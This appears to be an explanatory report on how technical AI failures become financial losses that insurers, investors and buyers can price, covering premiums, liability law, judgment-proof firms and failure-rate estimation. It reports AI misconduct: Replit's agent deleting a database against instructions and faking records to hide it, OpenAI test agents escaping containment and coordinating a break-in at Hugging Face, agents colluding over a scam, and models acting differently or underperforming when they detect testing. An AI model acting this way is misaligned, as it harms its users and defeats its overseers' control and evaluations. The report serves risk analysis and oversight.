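# Translating technical AI risks into financial risks that insurers, investors and buyers can price

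## What it means to price an AI risk

Pricing an AI risk means putting a monetary value on bearing the harm an AI system may cause. Engineers describe this harm in terms such as how often a chatbot makes up facts, how many attacks in a hundred get past its defences, or whether an AI agent (an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as making payments or changing files, with little human oversight) follows its instructions. Insurers, investors and companies that buy AI systems need these measures translated into dollars. Researchers in insurance, law and AI policy have recently begun to study how to do this and whether the resulting prices make AI safer.

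In a small, often-cited case from 2022, Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline eventually had to honour the discount. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for the insurance industry, lists the case among the common failures of AI agents. Suppose a travel company's agent has the same fault and handles 1,000,000 refund conversations a year.

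An engineer's report on the fault would give the share of test conversations in which the agent promised a refund that the company's rules do not allow. It might also list the kinds of question that trigger the fault. These findings help engineers repair the agent, but the finance director can't work out from them how much money to set aside. That requires an estimate of how many wrong promises the company will probably have to honour in the next twelve months, their average cost, and the small chance of a total several times larger.

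The price of a risk covers a set period, so it depends on the volume of activity in that period. At 1,000,000 conversations a year, even a fault rate of one in 100,000 means ten wrong promises, and a rate of one in 1,000 means a thousand. Insurers call the volume of activity the exposure.

The probability of a financial loss differs from the probability of an error, because some customers never act on a wrong promise and staff will catch others before any money moves. The size of the loss depends on things that testing the agent can't reveal, such as ticket prices and lawyers' fees.

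Pricing the risk also means identifying who pays, which is easy to forget. It may be the travel company, an insurer, or the firm that built the agent, if it agreed to cover the loss. Sometimes it is the customer, as when the agent wrongly refuses refunds instead of wrongly granting them. An engineer could log both errors at the same rate, but the refusals look like a saving in the company's accounts, at least until a regulator or a lawyer notices.

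### Expected loss, tail risk and the cost of capital

Frequency is the number of loss events expected in a year, and severity is the cost of one event. Multiplying frequency by average severity gives the expected loss, which is the average cost per year over many years.

Two companies with the same expected loss can face very different risks. If one loses about $100,000 every year and the other loses $10 million in one year out of 100 and nothing in the rest, both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year. But only the second has a serious tail risk, the risk of rare losses far larger than the average.

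The difference matters as soon as somebody else takes on the risk. To set a premium, the price of an insurance policy, an insurer starts with the expected loss and adds a loading for uncertainty, capital, expenses and profit. Rare, large losses are expensive to insure because the insurer needs enough capital to pay in a bad year as well as an average one. Trout and colleagues note that regulators typically require insurers to prepare for the worst year in 200. The capital held for that year belongs to investors who could put it elsewhere, and the yearly return they require is the cost of capital. Any company that borrows or sells shares faces such a cost.

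An insurer that covered only the second company would need nearly $10 million in capital. If its investors want a 10% annual return, that capital costs almost $1 million a year, on top of an expected loss of $100,000. Few customers would pay that much. If the insurer instead covers 1,000 such companies whose losses are independent of one another, it expects ten losses of $10 million in a year, and about 19 in the worst year out of 200. The nine extra losses require $90 million of capital, or $90,000 per policy, which costs $9,000 a year, about 99% less than the capital cost of insuring one company alone.

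The saving depends on losses occurring independently. If all 1,000 companies run agents on the same foundation model (a large general model that many companies build products on), one defect could in principle cause losses at all of them in the same year and leave the insurer with a $10 billion bill. This is called accumulation risk, and it is a large part of why insurers find AI harder to price than a travel company's record of bad refunds would suggest.

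### What insurers, investors and buyers decide

An insurer decides whether to cover a risk, then sets the premium and conditions. Insurers have often made no such decision about AI agents. Trout and colleagues call the risk "largely unpriced" and cite an estimate, as of March 2026, that over 90% of insurers' exposure to it sits in "silent coverage", meaning policies that may cover AI losses without mentioning or pricing them. The travel company's insurer, for example, may already cover the refund agent without knowing that it exists.

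Investors decide what to pay for a share in a company or what interest rate to charge it on a loan. They care about how much losses from wrong refunds could reduce its future profits and how uncertain those profits become, so they don't need a view on any single refund.

A buyer decides which AI system to buy and on what terms. One important term is an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover another party's losses. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims arising from its Copilot tools, and within months companies including OpenAI and Adobe offered similar protection. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that smaller vendors bought insurance so they could make comparable promises. Indemnities connect the three kinds of decision, because the customer wants a promise, the vendor needs an insurer to back it,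 and the insurer can demand safeguards before agreeing to cover it.

There seems to be demand for such arrangements. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their use of AI over worries about errors and malfunctions. More than 90% wanted insurance tailored to generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. People are readier to say they would buy something than to buy it, so these figures are stronger evidence that businesses are worried than that they would buy the insurance.

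### The argument for governing AI through markets

*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives the fullest general account of why these prices might matter to society as well as to the parties who pay them. It describes unpriced AI risk as a market failure. Companies fail to measure and reduce the costs they bear from AI, and they fail to price its externalities, which are costs that fall on outsiders. Both failures misdirect money. A company that overestimates its risk holds back from useful AI, while one that underestimates it, or leaves others to bear it, goes ahead with AI that does more harm than good.

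The travel company has both failures, and they need different remedies. Wrong promises of refunds cost the company money, so better information may be enough to make it act. Wrongful refusals cost its customers money, and better information alone gives the company little reason to stop them unless a court, a regulator or an angry public makes it pay. An insurer charges for losses that its policyholder would otherwise bear, so the premium doesn't reflect harm that the policyholder never has to pay for. The argument is therefore stronger for the first failure than for the second.

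Tomei and colleagues propose market governance, which means steering company behaviour through prices, contract terms and access to capital. They discuss four mechanisms, each with a case from another industry: insurance, auditing, procurement (how organisations choose and buy what they use) and due diligence (the checks investors make before they commit money). They say that other mechanisms exist.

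As commercial property insurance premiums rose in areas prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to negotiate better rates. Ideally, higher premiums for AI risks would likewise lead policyholders to reduce the underlying hazards. Some property owners also accepted higher deductibles, the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer does. A higher deductible lowers the premium mainly by shifting more of the loss to the owner, so a lower premium alone does not prove that anything has become safer.

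Audits give buyers and investors information that they could not get, or would not trust, from the company itself. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the video-call company Zoom gained a surge of users, and its weak encryption came under close scrutiny. It then hired outside security firms and strengthened its security as a result. The auditors helped Zoom find what to fix, but the pressure to hire them came from elsewhere, which suggests that audits are most useful when somebody is already demanding them.

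A buyer's power to set standards through procurement depends on how much it buys. NASA set strict reliability and safety rules for the contractors on its Apollo moon programme, and Tomei and colleagues credit those rules with raising standards across the aerospace industry. They also point to the US military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, and to Walmart and Apple, whose purchasing rules shape how suppliers operate. A travel company buying an AI agent to handle refunds has no comparable leverage, but many such companies might if they all asked for the same thing.

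The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 is the most awkward of the examples, because it is good evidence that investors punish a company after a disaster but is poor support for the idea that their due diligence looks for the risk beforehand. The spill released about 4.9 million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. It cost BP $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements, and BP's stock market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%. Investors then pressed the company to disclose its liabilities and the risks it was running, and Tomei and colleagues credit this pressure with improvements in safety and corporate governance.

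None of the four cases involves an AI system, so they show only that such mechanisms can work outside AI. To apply these mechanisms to AI, Tomei and colleagues want companies to disclose facts about their systems in a standard form that outsiders can compare. Without comparable facts, an insurer cannot tell a careful customer from a careless one and has to charge both the same. Tomei and colleagues also offer a formula that lowers an investment's expected return to account for its uncertainty.

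They do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society, and they want market mechanisms to work alongside regulation. Others who favour such mechanisms also give governments a large role. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) urges governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI losses from their policies. Once it is clear who carries the risk, businesses that use AI have a financial reason to prefer audited models, and developers have a reason to submit to audits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that making the best use of insurers against catastrophic risks from the largest developers would require a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (owned by its policyholders). The law would probably have to bring this about by requiring developers to buy cover. Whether insurance reduces harm at all is disputed, even for older risks such as cyberattacks.

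### Who makes the argument

Some of this literature comes from academics who don't sell insurance. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on culpability for what AI systems do, draws on the law professor Catherine Sharkey, who predicts that AI liability insurance will follow the path of cyber insurance once insurers have structured information about the risks. It also cites Josephine Wolff's history of cyber insurance and a white paper from the insurer Munich Re. Tomei, Jain and Franklin listed affiliations with research organisations and universities, including the Mercatus Center, which generally favours market solutions.

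Much of the practical detail, however, comes from people who sell AI insurance and safety audits. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a start-up that offers a safety standard for AI agents, audits against that standard, and liability insurance at prices meant to reflect how safe an agent is. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Goldman's *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2025). By September 2026 it had raised a total of $40 million, according to *AIUC $40m* by the consultant Neely (2026). Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Goldman that insurance for AI agents would be a $500 billion market by 2030.

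Kvist also co-wrote *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which has 37 authors. Four of them, including the lead author, Cristian Trout, work for AIUC. The others include academics, policy researchers, and employees of the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI. Only Trout is responsible for every claim in the paper; the other authors do not necessarily endorse them all, according to a note in the paper.

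One of those claims shows why the affiliations matter. AIUC estimates that about $200 billion of the extra output AI could bring the United States over ten years depends on insurance. Its staff took an International Monetary Fund forecast in which each country's gain from AI depends on a score for how prepared it is. They lowered the American score from 0.77 to 0.71 for a future with weaker institutions, raised it to 0.79 for one with stronger institutions, and took the difference in output. The arithmetic is sound, but AIUC chose the two scores itself. The $200 billion assumes that insurance could move the score that far, and Trout and colleagues give no evidence that it could.

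In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser is concerned that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. He compares this with credit rating agencies taking fees from the companies they rated, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on badly certified agents would hit AIUC directly. This gives AIUC a reason to certify carefully, but a weaker one wherever partner insurers bear the losses.

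Sellers of AI insurance do best when customers believe that the risk is serious and that someone can insure it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues both points at length, but it also concedes points that are bad for business. It says insurers are prudent to exclude AI from older kinds of policy, and it accepts that they will always struggle to price the criminal misuse of AI.

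## Turning a technical failure into a loss that someone must pay

A failure in an AI system costs money only if it harms somebody. The company running the system pays only if the harm falls on the company itself or the victim has some way to make it pay. The first step in pricing is therefore to trace each failure to a payer. For the travel company's refund agent, the procedure looks like this:

1. **Name the failure.** The agent promises a refund that the company's rules do not allow.
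2. **Name the harm.** A customer buys a ticket, or cancels a trip, because of the promise.
3. **Name the person harmed.** Here it is the customer, at least at first.
4. **Find the route to a payer.** The customer might sue over misleading information, enforce a contract, go to a regulator, or simply complain until the company gives in.
5. **Name the kind of financial loss.** The company pays compensation and spends staff time, perhaps also lawyers' fees, on the dispute.

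The size of a loss can depend far more on who is harmed and the legal route they take than on the technical fault. An engineer might log the following two cases as the same fault. Air Canada's chatbot gave out false information, and the airline had to pay one passenger about 800 Canadian dollars. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the solar company Wolf River Electric is suing for at least $110 million, alleging that Google's AI search summaries gave out false information about Wolf River's business practices.

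### Kinds of loss and the policies that might cover them

A failure can lead to compensation, repair costs, lost business, fines, legal defence costs and a damaged reputation. Trout and colleagues separate first-party losses, which affect the policyholder's own systems, data, operations or reputation, from legal liability, where the policyholder harms somebody else who then sues. A company that loses its database suffers a loss immediately, whatever the law says, but the compensation it owes to others depends on what a court would order or what the company will pay to settle.

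Businesses usually buy separate policies for these losses. Cyber insurance covers costs such as ransom demands, business interruption, system recovery, forensic investigation and legal fees (Rooprai and Saini, 2026, *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*). Business interruption is commonly the largest part of a claim. Professional liability insurance, which technology firms buy as "errors and omissions" cover, pays when a client loses money because of a faulty service. General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, and directors and officers insurance covers claims against a company's managers.

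The four types of failure in the table below, and their examples, come from Trout and colleagues. The failure types match insurance lines only approximately, because coverage depends on each policy's wording and some insurers now exclude AI losses.

| Type of failure | Example | Losses most likely to follow | Insurance that might respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: the system performs inconsistently or makes things up | Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy | Compensation, legal defence, lost reputation | Professional liability or errors and omissions; general liability if somebody is hurt |
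| Alignment: the system pursues something its developer or user did not intend | A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database | Own repair costs, lost business, compensation | Cyber for the customer's own losses; errors and omissions for the developer |
| Security: an attacker exploits the agent's autonomy or access to tools | An outside AI agent got into the consultancy McKinsey's internal AI platform | Own repair costs, lost business, fines, legal defence, compensation for exposed data | Cyber; crime insurance for stolen money |
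| Multi-agent: agents interact in ways nobody planned | In an experiment, two agents agreed with each other about a scam instead of checking it | Lost business and compensation, possibly at many companies at once | No obvious line; perhaps cyber, errors and omissions, or directors and officers |

The multi-agent example comes from a study in which nobody lost money, so insurers have little experience with such failures. Even for familiar failures, the parties may disagree about which policy should pay. Rosanes describes a likely dispute in which a business blames the developer of its agent, and the developer replies that the business set the agent up wrongly or gave it too much access. In 2024 criminals used deepfake video calls to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them about $25 million. None of Arup's own AI systems had failed, but Rosanes uses the case to show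 how a single loss could fall under crime, cyber and social-engineering cover. The insurers could argue over whether the employee made the transfer voluntarily.

AI agents can cause losses that existing cyber policies may not cover. For example, a policy that pays only for unauthorised access may not pay when a company's own agent wipes a database it had full permission to use. Rooprai and Saini report that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing the language of their cyber policies. One question is whether an autonomous AI system fits the traditional definition of an attacker.

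Legal defence costs money even when the policyholder wins. American consumers filed some 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, up 140% from 2024, according to a count cited by Trout and colleagues. Fines are harder to pass on to an insurer, because many legal systems restrict insurance against them.

### Air Canada's chatbot

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body whose decisions do not bind other courts, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the airline's website that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt flew and claimed the reduction, but months of emails failed to secure it.

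The tribunal treated the case as one of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it had negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada also pointed to its contract terms but never produced them, so the case does not settle whether well-drafted terms would have protected it.

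Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. An employee represented the airline, and the time its staff spent on the dispute may well have cost more than the award.

People often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination, but Rivers noted that Air Canada had not said what kind of chatbot it used, and the legal result did not depend on that. The case is therefore better evidence about who pays when an automated system misinforms a customer than about the faults of modern language models.

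The case also shows why the travel company can't treat every wrong promise as a valid legal claim. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice at the full fare. But many people who contact a refund agent have already bought their tickets. If the agent's promise doesn't change what they do, they may struggle to prove that relying on it cost them anything. The company might still pay them to keep their business or avoid an argument.

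### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells a coding agent that writes and changes software for its customers. In 2025 a customer told the agent to make no further changes. The agent then deleted the customer's live database and, as Trout and colleagues describe it, faked about 4,000 records to hide the deletion.

Here the harm falls first on the business using the agent. It has to pay to restore the data and loses any income it would have earned in the meantime, so the size of the loss depends heavily on its backups. The fake records could increase the loss, because staff may base decisions on them before noticing they are false, and will then have to check the real records too.

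The customer recovered the data, and Replit's chief executive promised a refund. If the data had been lost permanently, the customer would probably have had to seek further compensation mainly through its contract with Replit, and vendors' contracts often cap what they owe. The deployer can therefore be left with such a loss, even though the developer built the agent that caused it. The deployer's insurer would need to ask what the agent can delete, and the developer's insurer would need to ask what the developer has promised its customers.

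### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents appear to have been looking for answers to the test.

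The case fits more than one row of the table. It was a hack for Hugging Face, but for OpenAI it was both an alignment failure and a multi-agent failure, because the agents coordinated with one another. The victim's cyber insurer and the developer's liability insurer could therefore describe the event differently and both be right.

Hugging Face had to detect the intrusion, investigate it and work out whom to notify. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company reported no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets, though Xinhua reports that the intruders accessed five customer datasets. Rooprai and Saini wrote at the end of August that this and similar incidents at other laboratories had caused no reported damage. Even so, an investigation takes skilled staff away from other work, which is a loss to the victim. OpenAI had costs too, because the agents also compromised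 parts of its research infrastructure and it had to strengthen its safeguards.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the full records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July. Delangue wanted the computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences, so the $100 million was not an estimate of the damage. Four days later he told CNN that the two companies were having "good conversations" and that he did not want to sue. *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million* (Novak, 2026) quotes him as saying that a start-up of about 200 people did not necessarily have the legal resources, or the will, to do so. A victim with a strong grievance may therefore never file a claim, and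 a loss model that counts only legal claims would leave out its losses.

The break-in may have hurt Hugging Face's reputation, but it did not prevent a sale. *Nvidia buys Hugging Face, OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Astra* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Nvidia agreed in early September to buy the company for $12.9 billion. Nobody can observe what Nvidia would have paid without the break-in, and lost reputation is usually hard to price for this reason. Under Nvidia's ownership, a lack of legal resources would no longer be a reason for Hugging Face not to sue.

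On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology asked a San Francisco court to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without authorisation. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group seeks no damages and that Hugging Face is not a party to the case. OpenAI says the case is "completely without merit".

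California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after the Hugging Face hack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights the public shares. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

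The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, restitution of money the company improperly obtained, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. The penalties would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both defendants, but $5 billion if it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million users. Both counts are hypothetical, but an insurer estimating the loss would need to judge how courts will count violations, which it could not learn from testing the agents.

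It is also unclear whether a court will treat unsafe AI testing as a public nuisance, and whether Hugging Face will recover anything. The penalties would go to public funds, and restitution might not cover Hugging Face's investigation costs, because OpenAI never received that money. Other states may follow. Fifteen states had already demanded transparency from OpenAI in August, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Later that month Alabama announced a subpoena, an order to answer its investigators, in the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

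### Why liability law decides what can be priced

A premium reflects only the harm that the policyholder has to pay for, so the price of harm to outsiders depends on liability rules. The main ones are negligence, strict liability and contract, and an insurer has to predict something different under each.

Under negligence, the victim has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. If the travel company tests and monitors its agent properly and the agent still misleads a few customers, the company may owe them nothing. In that case, the customers bear the losses, and the price of the company's insurance doesn't include them. The insurer must estimate both how often the agent will fail and how often a court would find the company careless. The second estimate is especially uncertain because courts have decided few cases about what reasonable care means for an AI agent.

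Negligence liability can also discourage companies from learning from their failures. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cyber insurance that lawyers suppress investigation findings to avoid creating proof of carelessness. This protects the policyholder in a lawsuit but leaves all insurers with worse data.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, so the insurer can focus on how much harm the system will cause, with less guesswork about how a judge will view the company's conduct. The company also pays for failures that reasonable care would not have prevented, which gives it a reason to limit its use of a risky agent as well as to run it carefully. This can discourage useful AI as well as dangerous AI. In a product liability case, the victim must usually still prove that the product was defective, and it is not obvious whether an agent that errs once in 100,000 conversations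 counts as defective.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that strict liability nevertheless suits insurers who are expected to reduce risk, particularly if the law also makes a single party responsible for a given kind of harm. Insurers then have less reason to spend effort on shifting blame, because there are fewer possible defendants.

A contract lets the parties settle in advance who will pay for what, as the travel company and its vendor can do for wrong refunds. An insurer can read the maximum sum in the contract, which makes contractual liability the easiest kind to price. But a contract generally binds only those who signed it, and Hugging Face had no chance to negotiate over OpenAI's tests.

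### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive extends strict liability to software, including AI systems. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products put on the market after that date. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but courts can presume some of these when a company withholds evidence or technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

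The directive will make injuries from AI products easier to price in Europe, but those harmed in the three cases above would have had to rely on other law. It lets individuals claim compensation for death, injury, property damage and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, Replit's customer lost business data, and Hugging Face is a company.

In 2022, the European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. These claims therefore still depend on national rules, so an insurer covering the same agent in several member states has to consider each country's law.

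Most American liability law comes from the states. California's AB 316 stops a company from arguing in its defence that its AI caused the harm on its own, as Constantin explains in the report on the September lawsuit. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would be hard to make under such a rule. The statute doesn't make companies liable for everything their agents do, and a claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

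Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would change who pays when AI systems cause harm. The AI LEAD Act would move more losses onto developers by treating AI systems as products and letting people sue their developers in federal court for harm from defective ones. The RISE Act would shield developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, provided that the developers publish certain information about the tools. This would leave more of the losses with the professionals and their insurers.

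### When the payer cannot pay

Liability can make a company pay for harm only up to the amount the company has. Suppose a developer is worth $100 billion and has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year. If the disaster happens, shareholders can lose the whole company, but they normally owe nothing beyond what they invested. Their expected loss is therefore at most 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. Victims bear the other $4 billion, unless taxpayers step in.

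Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it can't pay in full for the harm it is liable for. Being judgment-proof affects a company's decisions long before any disaster. For example, a safeguard might cost $2 billion a year and halve the chance of the disaster, preventing $2.5 billion of expected harm. That makes it worth buying for society, but it saves the owners only $500 million, so they would turn it down on financial grounds.

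A safeguard that makes the disaster smaller may be worth even less to the company's owners. Reducing the harm from $500 billion to $200 billion would prevent $3 billion of expected harm a year, but the owners would save nothing, since either disaster would bankrupt the company.

The owners also have little reason to insure the full amount. The premium would be at least $5 billion a year to cover the expected loss alone, and the owners stand to lose only $1 billion. This is one argument for compulsory insurance and for special liability rules for extreme harm. The prospect of a government bailout weakens the owners' incentives further, a problem that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* calls "charity hazard". Managers may also have non-financial reasons to avoid a catastrophe, but prices do not reflect them.

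A small vendor can be judgment-proof for much smaller sums. If the travel company buys its agent from a start-up with little cash, the start-up's indemnity for wrong refunds may be worth little unless an insurer backs it.

### Harms with no payer

Nobody pays for some harms, however rich the company responsible. If fabricated answers make people slower to trust accurate information, millions of them each lose a little, and hardly any could show which AI system was to blame or what the loss was worth. The same is true of damage to public debate. Insurers have no claim to price in these cases because courts can't identify a victim to compensate.

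Small losses, such as a wrongly refused $40 refund, can also go unpaid because few people will spend days pursuing them. The company pays for them mainly when a group lawsuit or a public authority combines the claims. A state can sue without waiting for every affected person to hire a lawyer. Boone reports that at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT hurts children and gives dangerous medical advice, among other harms.

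Taking precautions against somebody else's AI also costs money. Bonta argues in the California complaint that governments, businesses and ordinary internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. Most of them have no obvious way to recover this money from OpenAI. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology argues that a cost of this kind gives it the right to sue, because the Hugging Face break-in forced it to divert staff and money.

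## Estimating how often a system will fail

The travel company can start by testing its refund agent in realistic conversations. If it finds 3 serious errors in 3,000 conversations, such as promising a refund that its rules do not allow, the error rate is 0.1%. At that rate, 1,000,000 conversations a year would produce about 1,000 serious errors.

Most of these errors will cost the company nothing. If 5% end in a paid loss, the expected frequency is 1,000,000 × 0.1% × 5%, or 50 paid losses a year.

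Three errors give only a rough estimate of the error rate, since another 3,000 conversations could easily have produced one or six. The usual measure of this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, which here runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. A test of this size would produce three or more errors only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were at the bottom of that interval, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were at the top.

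| | Error rate | Serious errors a year | Paid losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the interval | 0.0206% | 206 | 10 |
| Test result | 0.1% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Top of the interval | 0.292% | 2,920 | 146 |

The range of 10 to 146 accounts only for chance variation in the test. It assumes the 5% share is exact, although the company may have little evidence for it. If the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 10%, the range becomes 4 to 292. The calculation also assumes that whoever graded the conversations spotted every error.

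A test with no errors also leaves uncertainty. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would have about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 conversations without a mistake, so a clean result is compatible with a rate of up to about 0.1%, or 50 paid losses a year. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate after a clean test is three divided by the number of conversations. Showing that an error happens less than once in 100,000 conversations therefore takes about 300,000 clean ones, which is a lot of testing for one refund agent.

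Larger tests narrow the range only slowly. With 30 errors in 30,000 conversations, the estimate would still be 50 paid losses, but the range would be about 34 to 71.

### Why only some tests give a rate

The calculation works only if the test conversations resemble the ones the agent will have with customers. Trout and colleagues use the term "performance evaluation" for a test of a particular system under the conditions it will face in use. The failure rate in such a test can serve as an estimate of the real one, at least until claims data exist.

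Benchmarks are standard sets of tasks for comparing models with one another and over time. A model that scores 95% on a benchmark won't necessarily fail in 5% of a company's refund conversations, because the benchmark doesn't include that company's customers or refund rules. Trout and colleagues consider benchmarks useful for spotting trends and for a first sorting of applicants, but less useful for pricing a specific system. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adds that a pass or fail result doesn't measure the value of what the agent could damage or show whether anyone could claim for the damage.

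Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail. If 40 of 100 attacks succeed, the company learns that its agent is easy to manipulate, but not how many customers will try to manipulate it. Red teaming mainly helps insurers judge how bad a failure could be.

Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can learn an agent's loss rate only if the agent has a defined role, meaning one type of task and limited permissions. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the number of past cases an insurer needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of features needed to describe the agent's behaviour. The number of cases is manageable for a refund agent, but not for a general-purpose agent that books flights one day and edits software the next.

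Xu and colleagues also tried to estimate risk from logs of agents' actions. They scored each action on features such as whether it was reversible and how much it could affect. On 5,000 runs by coding agents, the score ranked a riskier run above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal is weak, and it may not carry over to agents that handle refunds. In coding, a burst of consequential actions often indicates a problem, but a customer service agent may fail because its rules stop it from acting at all.

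### How a good test can still mislead

Test conversations often differ from real use. Staff who write them tend to imagine short, clear questions, but real customers are often angry or confused, and some keep arguing. Trout and colleagues warn that safeguards that hold at a user's first message often weaken by the tenth. Suppose 10% of real conversations are long arguments, and the agent errs in 1% of those and 0.1% of the rest. The overall error rate is then 0.19%, and the company should expect 95 paid losses instead of the 50 it would expect at a rate of 0.1%.

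A test can also be too small to contain the rare questions that cause the worst failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict these failures from a small sample. For each question, the researchers find the probability *p* that the model gives a harmful answer, either by asking it many times or by calculating *p* directly from the model. A few questions usually account for much of the risk. The researchers convert each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. The points fall roughly on a straight line, which they extend to estimate *p* for the riskiest question in a much larger set.

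In experiments with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 questions to predict the highest risk among 90,000. Of their forecasts, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. That could help a developer decide whether a model needs more work before release, but an insurer needs more precision. If the travel company's estimated frequency were off by a factor of ten either way, it could have anywhere from 5 to 500 paid losses.

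A model that detects that it is being tested may behave differently from how it would with customers. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), this can lower the measured failure rate, if the model behaves well because it is being watched, or raise it, if the model behaves badly because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

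Evidence is mixed on how much models change their behaviour when they believe they are being tested. In *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026), models that were told an evaluation was under way distorted information less and took fewer risky actions, but also shifted slightly towards underperforming. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, warns that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which aspect of this awareness they measure.

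An insurer therefore can't correct the failure rate just by the share of tests that a model recognises as tests. The problem is probably smaller for honest mistakes, because an agent that misunderstands the company's fare rules is likely to misunderstand them in a test as well.

**Model updates.** The company's 0.1% applies to the version of the agent it tested. If the vendor replaces the underlying model in March, the January test may no longer be a good guide. A developer can replay old conversations with the new model before release to see how it responds, a method OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation. OpenAI recorded in advance its predictions of how often its GPT-5.4 Thinking model would show 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour in real use.

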